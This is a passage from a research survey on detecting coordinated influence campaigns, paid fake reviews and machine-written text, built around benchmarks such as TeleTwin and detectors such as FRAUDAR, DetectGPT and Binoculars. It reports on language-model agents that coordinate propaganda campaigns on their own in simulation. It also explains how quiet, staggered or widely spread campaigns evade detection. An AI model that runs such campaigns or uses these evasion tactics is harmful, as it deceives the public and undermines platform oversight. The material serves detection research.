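*Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested how the length of the time window affects detection in 14 verified influence campaigns. It linked accounts that reposted the same message within a window, using seven lengths from ten seconds to a day. Short windows revealed tightly synchronised groups. Longer ones revealed slower, looser groups but could also catch ordinary users, as Schoch and colleagues had found. The paper treats the right length as an open problem, and there may be no single answer, because a window that suits software posting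 on a timer will miss hired writers who work through a list over an afternoon.

They also tried overlapping windows, which should catch two reposts that fall just on either side of a window boundary. The overlap made almost no difference to precision or recall, possibly because their method already merges each window with the next before it looks for clusters.

### Coordination without deception

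A cluster shows that accounts behave alike, but it doesn't explain why. Pacheco and colleagues point out that social movements coordinate their hashtags to be noticed, and that share buttons on news websites make strangers post identical messages. Looking for bots doesn't settle the matter either, since in two of the three case studies where the researchers could check, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans on a bot-detection service.

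Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish coordinated from inauthentic behaviour in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*. They use "coordinated behaviour" for accounts that a network method flagged during Britain's 2019 election, since nobody could establish whether the accounts were authentic. They use "inauthentic" only for state-backed campaigns that a platform had identified.

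They then examined how far these accounts spread their material. For the British data, they reconstructed 49,331 chains of retweets and compared how many ordinary users the coordinated accounts reached directly with the most that the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions. By this measure, the accounts had limited influence. In simulations of spreading through retweet networks, several state-backed campaigns did as well as or better than the same number of accounts at the centre of the network. Both measures concern the spread of posts, so they do not show whether anyone changed their mind.

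### The TeleTwin benchmark

Nearly all these methods were developed on campaigns that reused links, hashtags or wording. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested what happens when a language model rewrites everything. They collected 1.07 million messages published between March and August 2025 by 195 public Telegram channels, chosen for their coverage of the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. A Telegram channel broadcasts one way to its subscribers, so they scored channels instead of individual accounts. They then inserted fictional campaigns into their copy of the data, posting nothing on Telegram, so they knew exactly which channels were fake.

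Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Every channel copied the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news as cover. It also published campaign posts, usually four a day, that pushed an invented story, such as one about a non-existent relief group that diverts aid convoys. The open model Qwen2.5-72B wrote the text.

The 20 configurations varied the wording, the timing, the number of channels, the use of links, the distinctiveness of the story and the number of campaign posts. Some ran during two calm weeks and others during the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war, when real channels posted far more. Antonakaki and Ioannidis generated each campaign three times and averaged the results.

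They tested five detectors:

- Identical text looks for the same normalised text in two channels within an hour.
- Same link looks for the same web address within an hour.
- Synchrony looks for channels that post in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity would predict.
- Word similarity looks for posts with a TF-IDF cosine of at least 0.6 within six hours.
- Embeddings looks for posts with an embedding cosine of at least 0.85 within six hours. The embedding model covers both English and Russian, so it can match a post with its translation.

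The detectors that count matching pairs of posts compute w for each pair of channels and score each channel by the sum of its five strongest ties. The table shows AUC for ten of the configurations. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the campaigns have ten channels, four campaign posts a day and no links. "Together" means within five minutes, and "staggered" means spread over six hours.

| Campaign | Identical text | Same link | Synchrony | Word similarity | Embeddings |
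|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, staggered | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Same, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Same, half in Russian | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Same, only 5 channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Same, in wartime | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
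| Same, vague story | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Vague story, reworded, 1 post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague story, in each channel's own voice, 1 post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Matching identical text detected copied posts perfectly, but scored only 0.36 to 0.53 against every reworded campaign. Matching posting times scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted together and 0.42 to 0.54 when they did not. Matching links worked only against campaigns that posted links. A score below 0.5 means that the detector rated the campaign as less suspicious than ordinary channels, probably because genuine channels sometimes repeat one another.

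Word similarity worked better, since a reworded post about an invented relief group still contains the group's name. It was less effective when the campaign was small, the story had no distinctive names, or the war produced many similar reports. Embeddings separated the campaign from the real channels almost perfectly in every configuration with four campaign posts a day, including those that mixed two languages.

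At one post a day, the embeddings detector failed in practice despite AUCs of 0.94 and 0.87. An AUC of 0.94 means that about 6 per cent of real channels score higher than a campaign channel, on average. With 195 real channels, that is about twelve, enough to fill the top ten places. Precision among the ten highest-scoring channels was 0.10 for the reworded campaign and 0.03 for the one written in each channel's own voice, so an analyst who checked those ten would usually find one fake channel or none.

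The formula for w helps to explain the drop. Over two weeks, a channel with ten cover posts and four campaign posts a day publishes 196 posts. If each campaign post matches one post in another campaign channel, the tie between the two channels is 56/196, or 0.29. With one campaign post a day, the tie is 14/154, or 0.09, and five such ties add up to about 0.45. In a calm week without any campaign, a tenth of the real channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured scored above 0.44, so by this measure a quiet campaign looks like a group of news channels that follow the same agencies.

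The benchmark's limits probably favour the detectors. One model wrote every campaign, and the fake channels had only two weeks of history. Real operators often use old accounts and can change tactics when they lose accounts. But they also make mistakes that these campaigns did not, as Alethea's investigation showed.

### Errors that fall on some communities more than others

Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels, then counted how many real channels were wrongly flagged. Embeddings flagged at most 0.3 per cent of real channels for the louder campaigns. For the quiet campaign in which each channel used its own voice, they flagged 16.6 per cent, or roughly 32 real channels for eight fakes.

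Those errors were spread unevenly across groups of channels. The detector flagged 30 per cent of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29 per cent of channels that aggregate open-source intelligence and 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran, but only 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. In wartime, the word-similarity detector showed the opposite bias, flagging 62.5 per cent of the Israeli channels and 8 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones.

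Some groups are small (only eight channels were Israeli), so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, it seems clear that false positive rates differ because both detectors tend to flag channels that relay the same sources, which some political communities do more than others. An average false positive rate hides this difference, so a platform using such a detector would need to check its errors separately for each community.

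### A background written by models

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation of the same Telegram community, which they call a digital twin. A language model simulated 100 real channels hour by hour, using examples of each channel's posts. The simulated channels received one another's messages and the real messages of 20 official and state-media channels. When the Iran–Israel war broke out, the simulated channels began to post more about it, though no prompt mentioned it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis then added campaign channels to the simulation.

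Every detector failed there. Embeddings had perfectly identified this kind of reworded campaign in the real data, but in this test they scored 0.61 and 0.58 in two runs. At the threshold that caught 80 per cent of campaign channels, they also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels, depending on the run.

The main reason was that the simulated channels all sounded alike. With no campaign present, the median coordination score was 0.14 for real channels and 6.1 for simulated ones, about 40 times higher. (Scores can be this high because one post may match many others.) The simulated campaign channels also diluted their campaign posts by publishing about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis consider this much less important.

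They take the result as a warning that campaigns will be harder to spot as more ordinary people write with AI. This is plausible, but the simulation probably exaggerates the size of the effect. All the simulated channels ran on one model and reacted to the same headlines, whereas real users write about many things with different models and often edit the result. A simple classifier could also tell the simulated channels' posts from the real channels' posts with an AUC of 0.96.

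The simulation also showed that a successful campaign can be hard to distinguish from the people it persuades. When ordinary channels followed campaign channels, 10 to 15 ordinary channels in each run retold the invented story in their own posts. The detectors wrongly flagged some of these channels as part of the campaign. When no ordinary channel followed the campaign, none retold the story.

### Agents that coordinate without human direction

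In TeleTwin, the researchers planned the campaigns and the model wrote the text. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), the models also decided what to do. The study simulated a small version of X with 50 agents, each a language model with a persona, a memory and a choice of actions such as posting, reposting, commenting and following. Ten agents were operators told to promote a political candidate and spread a new hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

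The researchers tested three conditions. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held a private meeting every five rounds, where they proposed tactics and received a joint plan compiled by a separate agent. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
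|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Density of ties among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Operators that knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as closely as operators that planned together. One agent's stated reason for choosing to repost a message was that several teammates had already engaged with it. Ordinary agents also reposted the operators more, on average 0.75 times per post when the operators knew only their goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates and 1.19 times when they planned together. But ordinary agents did not comment more, and the operators' audience did not become more diverse.

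It is less clear how spontaneous this was. The main text says that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but the appendix describes the prompt for known teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The operators concentrated on each other even in the goal-only condition, which avoids this problem. Still, ten agents that push the same candidate in a world of 50 can hardly avoid noticing one another. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the team later got consistent results with 500 agents.

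The comparison with ordinary agents also makes the detection signals look stronger than they are. The ordinary agents held opposing views, so their posts would differ more than those of ten agents promoting one candidate. A harder test would compare the operators with genuine supporters of the same candidate. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and the uniformity that spoiled TeleTwin's simulation may have affected this one too.

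### AI swarms and the traces they would leave

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of campaigns made up of such agents. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work on several platforms. They argue that realistic profile pictures, local slang and irregular posting rhythms could defeat detectors that rely on synchrony. TeleTwin's staggered campaigns support the point about timing. Schroeder and colleagues say the wider harm to democracy is conditional, and note that the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

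Their first proposed defence is to monitor continuously for improbable coordination, with public audits, so that platforms judge whether accounts are independent instead of whether their posts are true. They expect attackers to respond by imitating the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. They also recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms, but TeleTwin is a reason for caution, since a simulation whose ordinary users are too uniform can make a good detector look useless.

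The traces a swarm would leave depend on its purpose. If three hundred accounts are meant to make one post look popular, they all have to like or repost it. Even if they do so at different times, they still overlap in the posts they like or repost. Pacheco and colleagues built their White Helmets network from overlap in reposts, without requiring that the reposts happen close together in time. The operators in Orlando and colleagues' simulation had two to three times as much of this overlap as ordinary agents, even though nobody told them which posts to share.

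A swarm that writes original comments has no such object in common. Detectors can still use the shared message, the places where the comments appear and the accounts themselves. The message is a strong signal only if each account repeats it often, and accounts that post rarely are even harder to catch when detectors ignore those with little activity. Alethea's PromptPasta network averaged about one post per account a day, so its accounts would have needed more than a week to reach the eight posts that Pacheco and colleagues required in their test of synchrony.

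Traces of how someone set the accounts up do not depend on the writing at all. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for them on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7 per cent) showed at least one of four signs that a hidden operator ran several of them:

- identical posts under different names
- activity in the same ten-minute windows
- names with the same beginning and different numbers
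- replies to their own posts

Any one of these signs is weak evidence, since two strangers can easily pick similar names. Only twenty agents showed three or more signs, including seven with variants of the name FloClaw. Moltbook's agents were under no pressure to hide, so a covert swarm would probably leave fewer signs.

### Crude campaigns are still common

*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) examines how 1,065,150 accounts on X actually behaved. The accounts wrote mostly in Chinese, but were found among posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X had classified as Japanese. The study counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. It counted an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts were such texts.

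By this test, 734,173 accounts, or 68.9 per cent, were coordinated, and they had published about 495 million posts. When applied to one month of posts, the same test flagged 63.0 per cent of the Chinese-language accounts and 10.7 per cent of the Japanese-language ones. Small changes disguised many of the repeated posts. Ichikawa and colleagues removed emoji, spaces, links and the names of mentioned users before comparing texts. The most frequent text then accounted for 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched exactly before.

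The accounts showed other signs of automation. The median gap between account creations was 8.9 seconds, and the median account posted for only about 1.8 days. More than half of their mentions were of one another. Only 0.038 per cent of their posts made political claims, while 22.6 per cent offered easy money or made similar solicitations and nearly 30 per cent were phrases with no message. Much of this activity therefore looks like spam rather than astroturfing in the strict sense, though the techniques are the same.

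When Ichikawa and colleagues checked, X had suspended 96.79 per cent of the coordinated accounts, compared with 22 per cent of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. They treat this as support for their method but not as ground truth, because X does not publish its reasons for suspending accounts. An operator who expects to lose an account within days may not find better writing worth even the small cost of a language model. Their count shows that crude copying was still widespread in early 2026, but not what share of all campaigns used it, because their method cannot find campaigns that reword every post.

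## Finding groups of fake reviewers

Every paid review has to appear on the seller's own product page, whereas a campaign on a social network can avoid sharing links and use a language model to vary its wording. An account with a believable history takes money or effort to obtain, so whoever controls it will usually sell its reviews to several sellers. As a result, the same few accounts appear together on the same few products.

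Researchers find groups of fake reviewers with a graph that links each reviewer to the products they reviewed. Genuine buyers of a kettle have little else in common, so their other reviews are spread across the catalogue. Accounts for hire review many of the same products, so they form a dense cluster. The graph doesn't include the text of the reviews, so more convincing text doesn't change it.

### Scoring a dense patch

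Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, give a suspicion score to any set S of reviewers and products:

g(S) = f(S) / |S|

Here |S| is the number of reviewers and products in the set, and f(S) is the total weight of the reviews that connect them. Dividing by the number of possible reviews instead of |S| would give the highest possible density to a single customer who reviewed a single product.

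Each review has a weight of 1/log(d + 5), where d is the number of reviews the product has. Reviews of popular products need a lower weight because these products get reviews from everyone, including paid reviewers.

Suppose four paid accounts each review the same kettle, lamp and charger, which have no other reviews. To look normal, each also reviews a bestselling novel. The novel has 1,000 reviews, and its other 996 reviewers have reviewed nothing else. With natural logarithms, a review of the kettle, lamp or charger weighs 1/log 9, or 0.455, and a review of the novel weighs 1/log 1,005, or 0.145.

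| Set | Members | Reviews inside | Score if every review weighs 1 | Score with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid accounts, kettle, lamp, charger | 7 | 12 | 1.71 | 0.78 |
| The same, plus the novel | 8 | 16 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Everyone and everything | 1,004 | 1,012 | 1.01 | 0.15 |

Without the discount, the most suspicious set would include an innocent novel.

No program could try every possible set, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the member with the least total weight attached to it. It then returns the highest-scoring set found along the way. In the example, the 996 ordinary readers go first, since each has a weight of only 0.145. The novel goes next, because its four remaining reviews add up to 0.58. That leaves the seven guilty members with a score of 0.78. Removing a paid account would lower the score to 0.68, so FRAUDAR returns the seven. Hooi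 and colleagues prove that the set it returns always scores at least half as high as the best possible set.

### Why camouflage fails

The four reviews of the novel are camouflage, which paid accounts post to look like ordinary customers. They do not lower the score of the seven, because they fall outside the set and the discount depends only on how many reviews each product has. If FRAUDAR instead discounted reviews by busy reviewers, every extra review would make an account's paid reviews look less suspicious. The same reasoning applies to hijacked accounts, where the previous owners' genuine reviews act as camouflage.

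Genuine reviews of the kettle itself do help the seller. If the kettle, lamp and charger each had 46 genuine reviews as well, the score of the seven would fall from 0.78 to 0.43. A seller can't order genuine reviews, but a successful product will attract them.

Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR by adding 200 fake accounts and 200 fake products to a sample of Amazon data with 2,000 of each. Its F-measure, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was above 0.95, with or without camouflage, as long as the fake accounts had reviewed at least 4 per cent of the fake products, or about eight each. They also ran it on a Twitter graph of 1.47 billion follows, where it found 4,031 accounts that between them made 68 per cent of all possible follows to a group of 4,313. People who checked a sample without knowing which accounts it had flagged judged 57 per cent of the flagged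 followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25 per cent of unflagged accounts with similar follower counts.

Honest people also form dense patches. Five fans who have each reviewed the same twelve detective novels would score 60/17, or about 3.5, before the discount, twice the score of the paid accounts in the example. A fake patch that is much sparser than the densest honest one will probably go unnoticed.

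The approach is still in use. *Dupin* (2025) describes a faster version for graphs with billions of links. It was developed with Grab, a payments and food-delivery company in Southeast Asia, to find groups that abuse coupons and rebates. Other work tries to tell the hired workers apart. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) takes the accounts that reviewed one app, links them by their other shared activity, then repeatedly cuts the graph where the links are weakest. Each remaining group may belong to a different worker.

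### Amazon sellers who recruited on Facebook

Ground truth is scarce for reviews too, but He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, obtained it by watching sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. On a typical day in 2020 they found about 23 such groups, each with some 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews. Research assistants randomly sampled roughly 1,500 of the products on offer, and the researchers compared these with 2,714 competing products from the same Amazon search results.

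They then linked any two products that had reviewers in common and computed four numbers for each product:

- Degree counts the reviewers it shares with other products.
- Eigenvector centrality is high if it shares reviewers with products that themselves share many.
- PageRank is similar, but a link counts for less if it comes from a product with many links.
- The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among its linked products that also have reviewers in common.

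A classifier learned from 80 per cent of the products and had to sort the rest into buyers of fake reviews and others.

| Information used | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers (all four numbers) | 0.89 | 80% | 16% |
| Clustering and eigenvector centrality only | 0.88 | 79% | 17% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 0.87 | 75% | 14% |
| Words in the reviews | 0.86 | 56% | 7% |
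| Images | 0.59 | 34% | 21% |
| Everything | 0.93 | 83% | 12% |

Two features based on shared reviewers performed slightly better than a thousand features based on words. They also only slightly outperformed ratings and timing, and the word features produced the fewest false positives. The main advantage of shared reviewers is that a seller can't easily change them, because fake reviews come from the relatively few people who take part in the market, while genuine buyers come from Amazon's millions of customers.

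Even the best combination is too inaccurate to justify punishing sellers by itself. If one product in twenty had paid reviews, only about 27 per cent of the products it flagged would have them. Some of the apparent false positives may have been correct, though, since nobody could confirm that the competing products had no paid reviews.

He and colleagues also tried the method without labels on Amazon's whole Home & Kitchen category, which had 65,000 products and 11 million reviews. They sorted the products into 20 clusters by shared reviewers, ratings and timing. Two clusters, with 3.4 per cent of the products, contained about 70 per cent of the products that their classifier labelled as fake-review buyers. This agreement is encouraging but partly circular, because the classifier used much the same information as the clustering.

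### What newer detectors add

The Facebook data are now more than six years old, and newer detectors learn patterns from the graph instead of using a few hand-picked numbers. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network, which describes each reviewer partly by the products and reviewers around them in the graph. The model also uses the time between reviews, how varied a reviewer's connections are, and how much the pattern of connections repeats.

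Its AUC on Amazon was 0.945 for products with more than 200 reviews, 0.885 for those with 50 to 200, and 0.835 for those with fewer than 50. It is therefore weakest on new products, where a few fake reviews can change the rating most. The headline accuracy of 89.8 per cent is the same as the accuracy for products with more than 200 reviews.

A model trained on Amazon scored 0.858 on Yelp without further training, and 0.898 when given labels for 5 per cent of the Yelp data. The version that ignored text scored 0.760 on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. The patterns the model learned seem to carry over between similar English-language review sites but less well to a very different platform.

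Zhang and colleagues removed reviewers with fewer than three reviews before the test, reasoning that groups are less likely to include them. But an operator trying to evade graph-based detection would use such accounts, so the test provides little evidence about campaigns that spread their orders across many accounts.

### Ratings, bursts and one-time reviewers

Review sites can also use the timing of reviews, a simpler signal that does not depend on the text. If a kettle averages two reviews a day, and buyers review independently, the chance of ten or more on a given day is about 1 in 20,000. A day with ten reviews is therefore worth checking, although a sale or a popular video could explain it. *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes* (Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos, 2017) combines such spikes with the graph because some operators buy large pools of accounts to make their attacks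 less obvious.

Ratings are harder to interpret because honest ratings are already lopsided. In a large collection of Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, 72 per cent gave five stars, 15 per cent gave one, and 13 per cent gave anything in between. A product with almost nothing but five-star reviews may have fake reviews or may just be good. It helps to compare the product with similar ones, or to look for a sudden change in its mix of ratings.

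A single review from an account is a traditional warning sign, but many honest customers also review only once. The Home & Kitchen data contain 11 million reviews from 6.1 million reviewers, fewer than two each on average. He and colleagues note that platforms tend to distrust new reviewers more than experienced ones. This distrust is probably right in general, but their results suggest that a group of experienced reviewers also writes many of the fakes.

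### Real customers for hire

A language model can write a review, but it can't by itself supply the purchase behind it. Review brokers supply that by hiring real customers. Oak and Shafiq (2021), in *The Fault in the Stars*, posed as buyers in Facebook groups, obtained lists of about 1,600 products from eight brokers' agents, and surveyed 38 agents and 36 buyers. A typical deal works like this:

1. An agent offers a free product in a Facebook group, usually without naming the brand or giving a link.
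2. The buyer finds it on Amazon by searching for keywords, browses some competing products, and pays the full price.
3. After delivery, the buyer posts a five-star review and sends the agent a screenshot.
4. The seller refunds the buyer through PayPal and pays the agent a commission, $4.42 on average.

A review bought through an agent comes from a real person with a genuine purchase history, and the site may mark it as a verified purchase. Agents ask buyers to spend at least a minute looking at similar products. Some buyers also space out their paid reviews and write a few negative ones. These habits weaken most signals about a single account, including its age, its bursts of activity and its average rating.

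Oak and Shafiq trained a classifier on 36 traits, such as the length, rating and tone of a product's reviews. Its accuracy was 82 per cent, which they consider too low for a working system. Even that figure may be too high, because their comparison products were all sold by Amazon itself and so probably differed from small sellers' goods in other ways. Over six weeks, Amazon removed only 20 of the 1,600 or so products. A platform such as Amazon could do better than a classifier built from public data, because it can see search histories and internet addresses that outsiders can't.

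He et al. drew their sample from the same kind of Facebook groups, but the sellers could still be identified by the reviewers they shared. Hiring real customers hides individual accounts much better than it hides the group. The 23 groups had at most 368,000 distinct members, and probably far fewer, because the buyers Oak and Shafiq surveyed belonged to six groups on average.

Spreading the reviews over more accounts makes the group harder to detect from the graph. In the earlier example, suppose twelve accounts write one review each, instead of four accounts writing three each. The kettle, lamp and charger still get four reviews apiece, but the score falls from 0.78 to 0.36, and no two products share a reviewer. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) mentions a campaign on the Chinese network Weibo that used 3 million fake accounts to follow only 20 people,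 which left the density close to normal. It finds FRAUDAR vulnerable to this tactic.

If a site requires a purchase before a review, an operator who spreads fake reviews among more reviewers must recruit and refund more customers. On sites where anyone can post, the operator needs only more accounts, and a language model can easily give each one a history of ordinary reviews. Graph-based detection is therefore likely to remain useful for longer on sites like Amazon than on sites open to all.

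Brokers have kept adapting, according to *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company.

### Trustpilot reviews after new AI releases

Most of this evidence concerns human reviewers. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, look for signs that language models have changed what people post, without trying to recognise AI text. They collected 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024, and listed ten dates on which OpenAI released a model, cut its prices or both. If these releases and price cuts make faking reviews easier, fakes should increase soon afterwards.

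About 60 per cent of the reviews were verified, meaning that Trustpilot linked them to a confirmed transaction or experience. Lerman and colleagues assume that verified reviews are much harder to fake and use them as a control group. Within each company, they compare the seven days before each date with the seven days after, and subtract the change in verified reviews from the change in unverified ones. The effect of a bad week that changes both groups equally cancels out. This difference-in-differences comparison covers 2.8 million reviews.

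Before the OpenAI dates, unverified reviews already averaged about one star lower than verified ones. Afterward, unverified reviews became slightly more negative, while verified reviews barely changed. The table gives the change in unverified reviews beyond the change in verified ones.

| Dates | Average rating | Share of one-star reviews | Share of five-star reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | −0.017 stars | +0.34 points | −0.46 points |
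| New models only (four dates) | −0.032 stars | +0.70 points | −0.86 points |
| Price cuts only (four dates) | −0.005 stars | −0.02 points | −0.16 points |
| Both at once (two dates) | −0.011 stars | +0.20 points | −0.34 points |

The shares are in percentage points, and only the results for all ten dates and for new models are statistically significant. An increase of 0.34 points is about one extra one-star review in every 300, averaged over companies and days. The effect peaked three to five days after the dates and then faded. It was clearest among companies with the fewest and the most reviews. After new models came out, companies also got between 20 and 99 unverified reviews on about one more day in every 10,000.

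The small effect of price cuts is not surprising. The average Trustpilot review is 33 words long, so even at March 2023 prices a dollar would have paid for the text of roughly 10,000 reviews. Any effect would have to come from better writing or greater ease of use.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms used the new models more to attack rivals than to praise themselves. Fake complaints are harder to trace than fake praise because any competitor could have posted them, whereas a praised firm is an obvious suspect. Negative reviews also tend to influence customers more, and a detailed, believable complaint may be harder to write without a good model.

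The shift could have other causes. Trustpilot removes about 6 per cent of submitted reviews as fake, and the data contain only the reviews that remain. If its filter catches fake praise more often than fake complaints, firms might be producing plenty of both. The filter might also have changed around the same dates, although Lerman and colleagues think a general change would not have affected mainly the smallest and largest companies. Unhappy customers might also have used new chatbots to write honest complaints.

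Lerman and colleagues' own figures give some reason to doubt that there was a wave of attacks. The share of one-star reviews rose, but the number did not. The number of unverified one-star reviews fell slightly relative to verified reviews. That comparison is unreliable because the two groups were already diverging before the OpenAI dates, but it doesn't support the claim that rivals posted more complaints. The similarity of the reviews to one another did not change either, though the researchers had expected AI text to be more uniform.

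The result for new models also depends on only four dates. One of them, in December 2024, was the release of a small model for real-time conversation, which would be an odd choice for faking reviews, and the following week included Christmas. The statistical tests account for unusual companies, but not fully for an unrelated event that could have affected unverified reviews at many companies on the same date. There is fairly good evidence of a small shift, but only weak evidence that rivals caused it.

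The study can't show how common AI-written fakes are. If they made up 5 per cent of unverified reviews in both the week before a release and the week after, the estimated effect would be zero. Lerman and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as a lower bound on AI activity, but it is a lower bound only if AI caused the change.

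## Recognising machine-written text in a single post

Lerman and colleagues looked for the effects of language models without deciding which reviews a model had written. Many detectors are designed to identify machine-written text. Unless the company behind the model has marked the text at its source, they can use only the words themselves. Statistical detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, while trained classifiers learn from labelled examples to distinguish human and machine writing.

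### Predictable words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one, usually a likely one. A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text. After "This kettle boils water very", a model might give "quickly" a probability of 0.6 and "theatrically" a probability of 0.0001. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 0.5 for "quickly" and 9.2 for "theatrically". Log-perplexity is the average surprise over all L tokens of a text:

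log PPL = −(1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

People choose unlikely words more often than models do, so low perplexity, meaning that a language model finds the text predictable, suggests a machine. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) show that this test can miss machine-written text. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text, because the detector scored the odd pairing of words without the prompt that explained it. A detector can also make the opposite error and flag a real customer who writes "Great kettle, works as described", since that sentence is predictable whoever writes it.

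### DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compare a text with slightly altered versions of itself. A separate model blanks out two-word stretches until it has hidden 15 per cent of the words, then fills the gaps with words of its own. It does this about 100 times. If p(x) is the probability of the whole original text and p(x̃) the probability of an altered version, the score is:

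d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

A model's own text is near a local peak of probability because the model tends to pick likely words. Almost any change makes the text less likely, so d is large. Changes to a person's text may raise or lower its probability, so d tends towards zero. The score approximates the curvature of the probability function around the text.

DetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.95 on news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this type. But it works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which a platform will rarely have. It must also run that model about a hundred times for each text.

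Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed most of the cost. They leave the text as it is and look at each position in turn, comparing the actual token with others that the model could have chosen there. The average log-probability of texts made from such alternatives is μ, and their standard deviation is σ:

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

The score measures how far the writer's choices were above or below what the model would typically have produced in the same places. Human texts scored around 0 and machine texts around 3. The method ran 340 times faster than DetectGPT. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, using other models in their place, it reached an AUC of 0.93, against 0.72 for DetectGPT.

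### The Binoculars ratio

Hans and colleagues solve the capybara problem with two closely related models. They divide the text's actual surprise by the surprise that one would expect from a machine in the same context:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The denominator is the cross-perplexity, which uses the two models' probabilities p₁ and p₂ for every possible token v at every position:

log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) log p₂(v)

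The denominator is the average surprise, measured with one model, as if the other had chosen every token. An unusual subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio changes little. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine text. In tests on news, student essays and creative writing, the method detected more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000.

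Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT do not need examples of machine-written text, so they are easy to apply to a new model. However, both depend on the model that wrote the text being similar to the models used to measure it.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

To train a classifier, a developer collects texts known to be written by humans or machines and adjusts a neural network until it sorts them correctly. The developer doesn't have to specify what to look for, so the network may pick up favourite words, sentence rhythm, punctuation or anything else that separates the two groups, including accidents of how the developer collected them. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) gives the example of ChatGPT's answers, which tend to be longer than people's answers to the same question, so a classifier trained on such pairs may learn to flag long human texts.

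Pangram, a commercial detector, reduces this problem by training on matched pairs, in which a model writes a close counterpart to each human text. Its developers also find human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and train it on them again, a method called hard-negative mining. GPTZero, another commercial detector, has a reputation as a perplexity tool, and the research group Epoch AI still describes it that way. But *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that GPTZero now also relies on a neural classifier.

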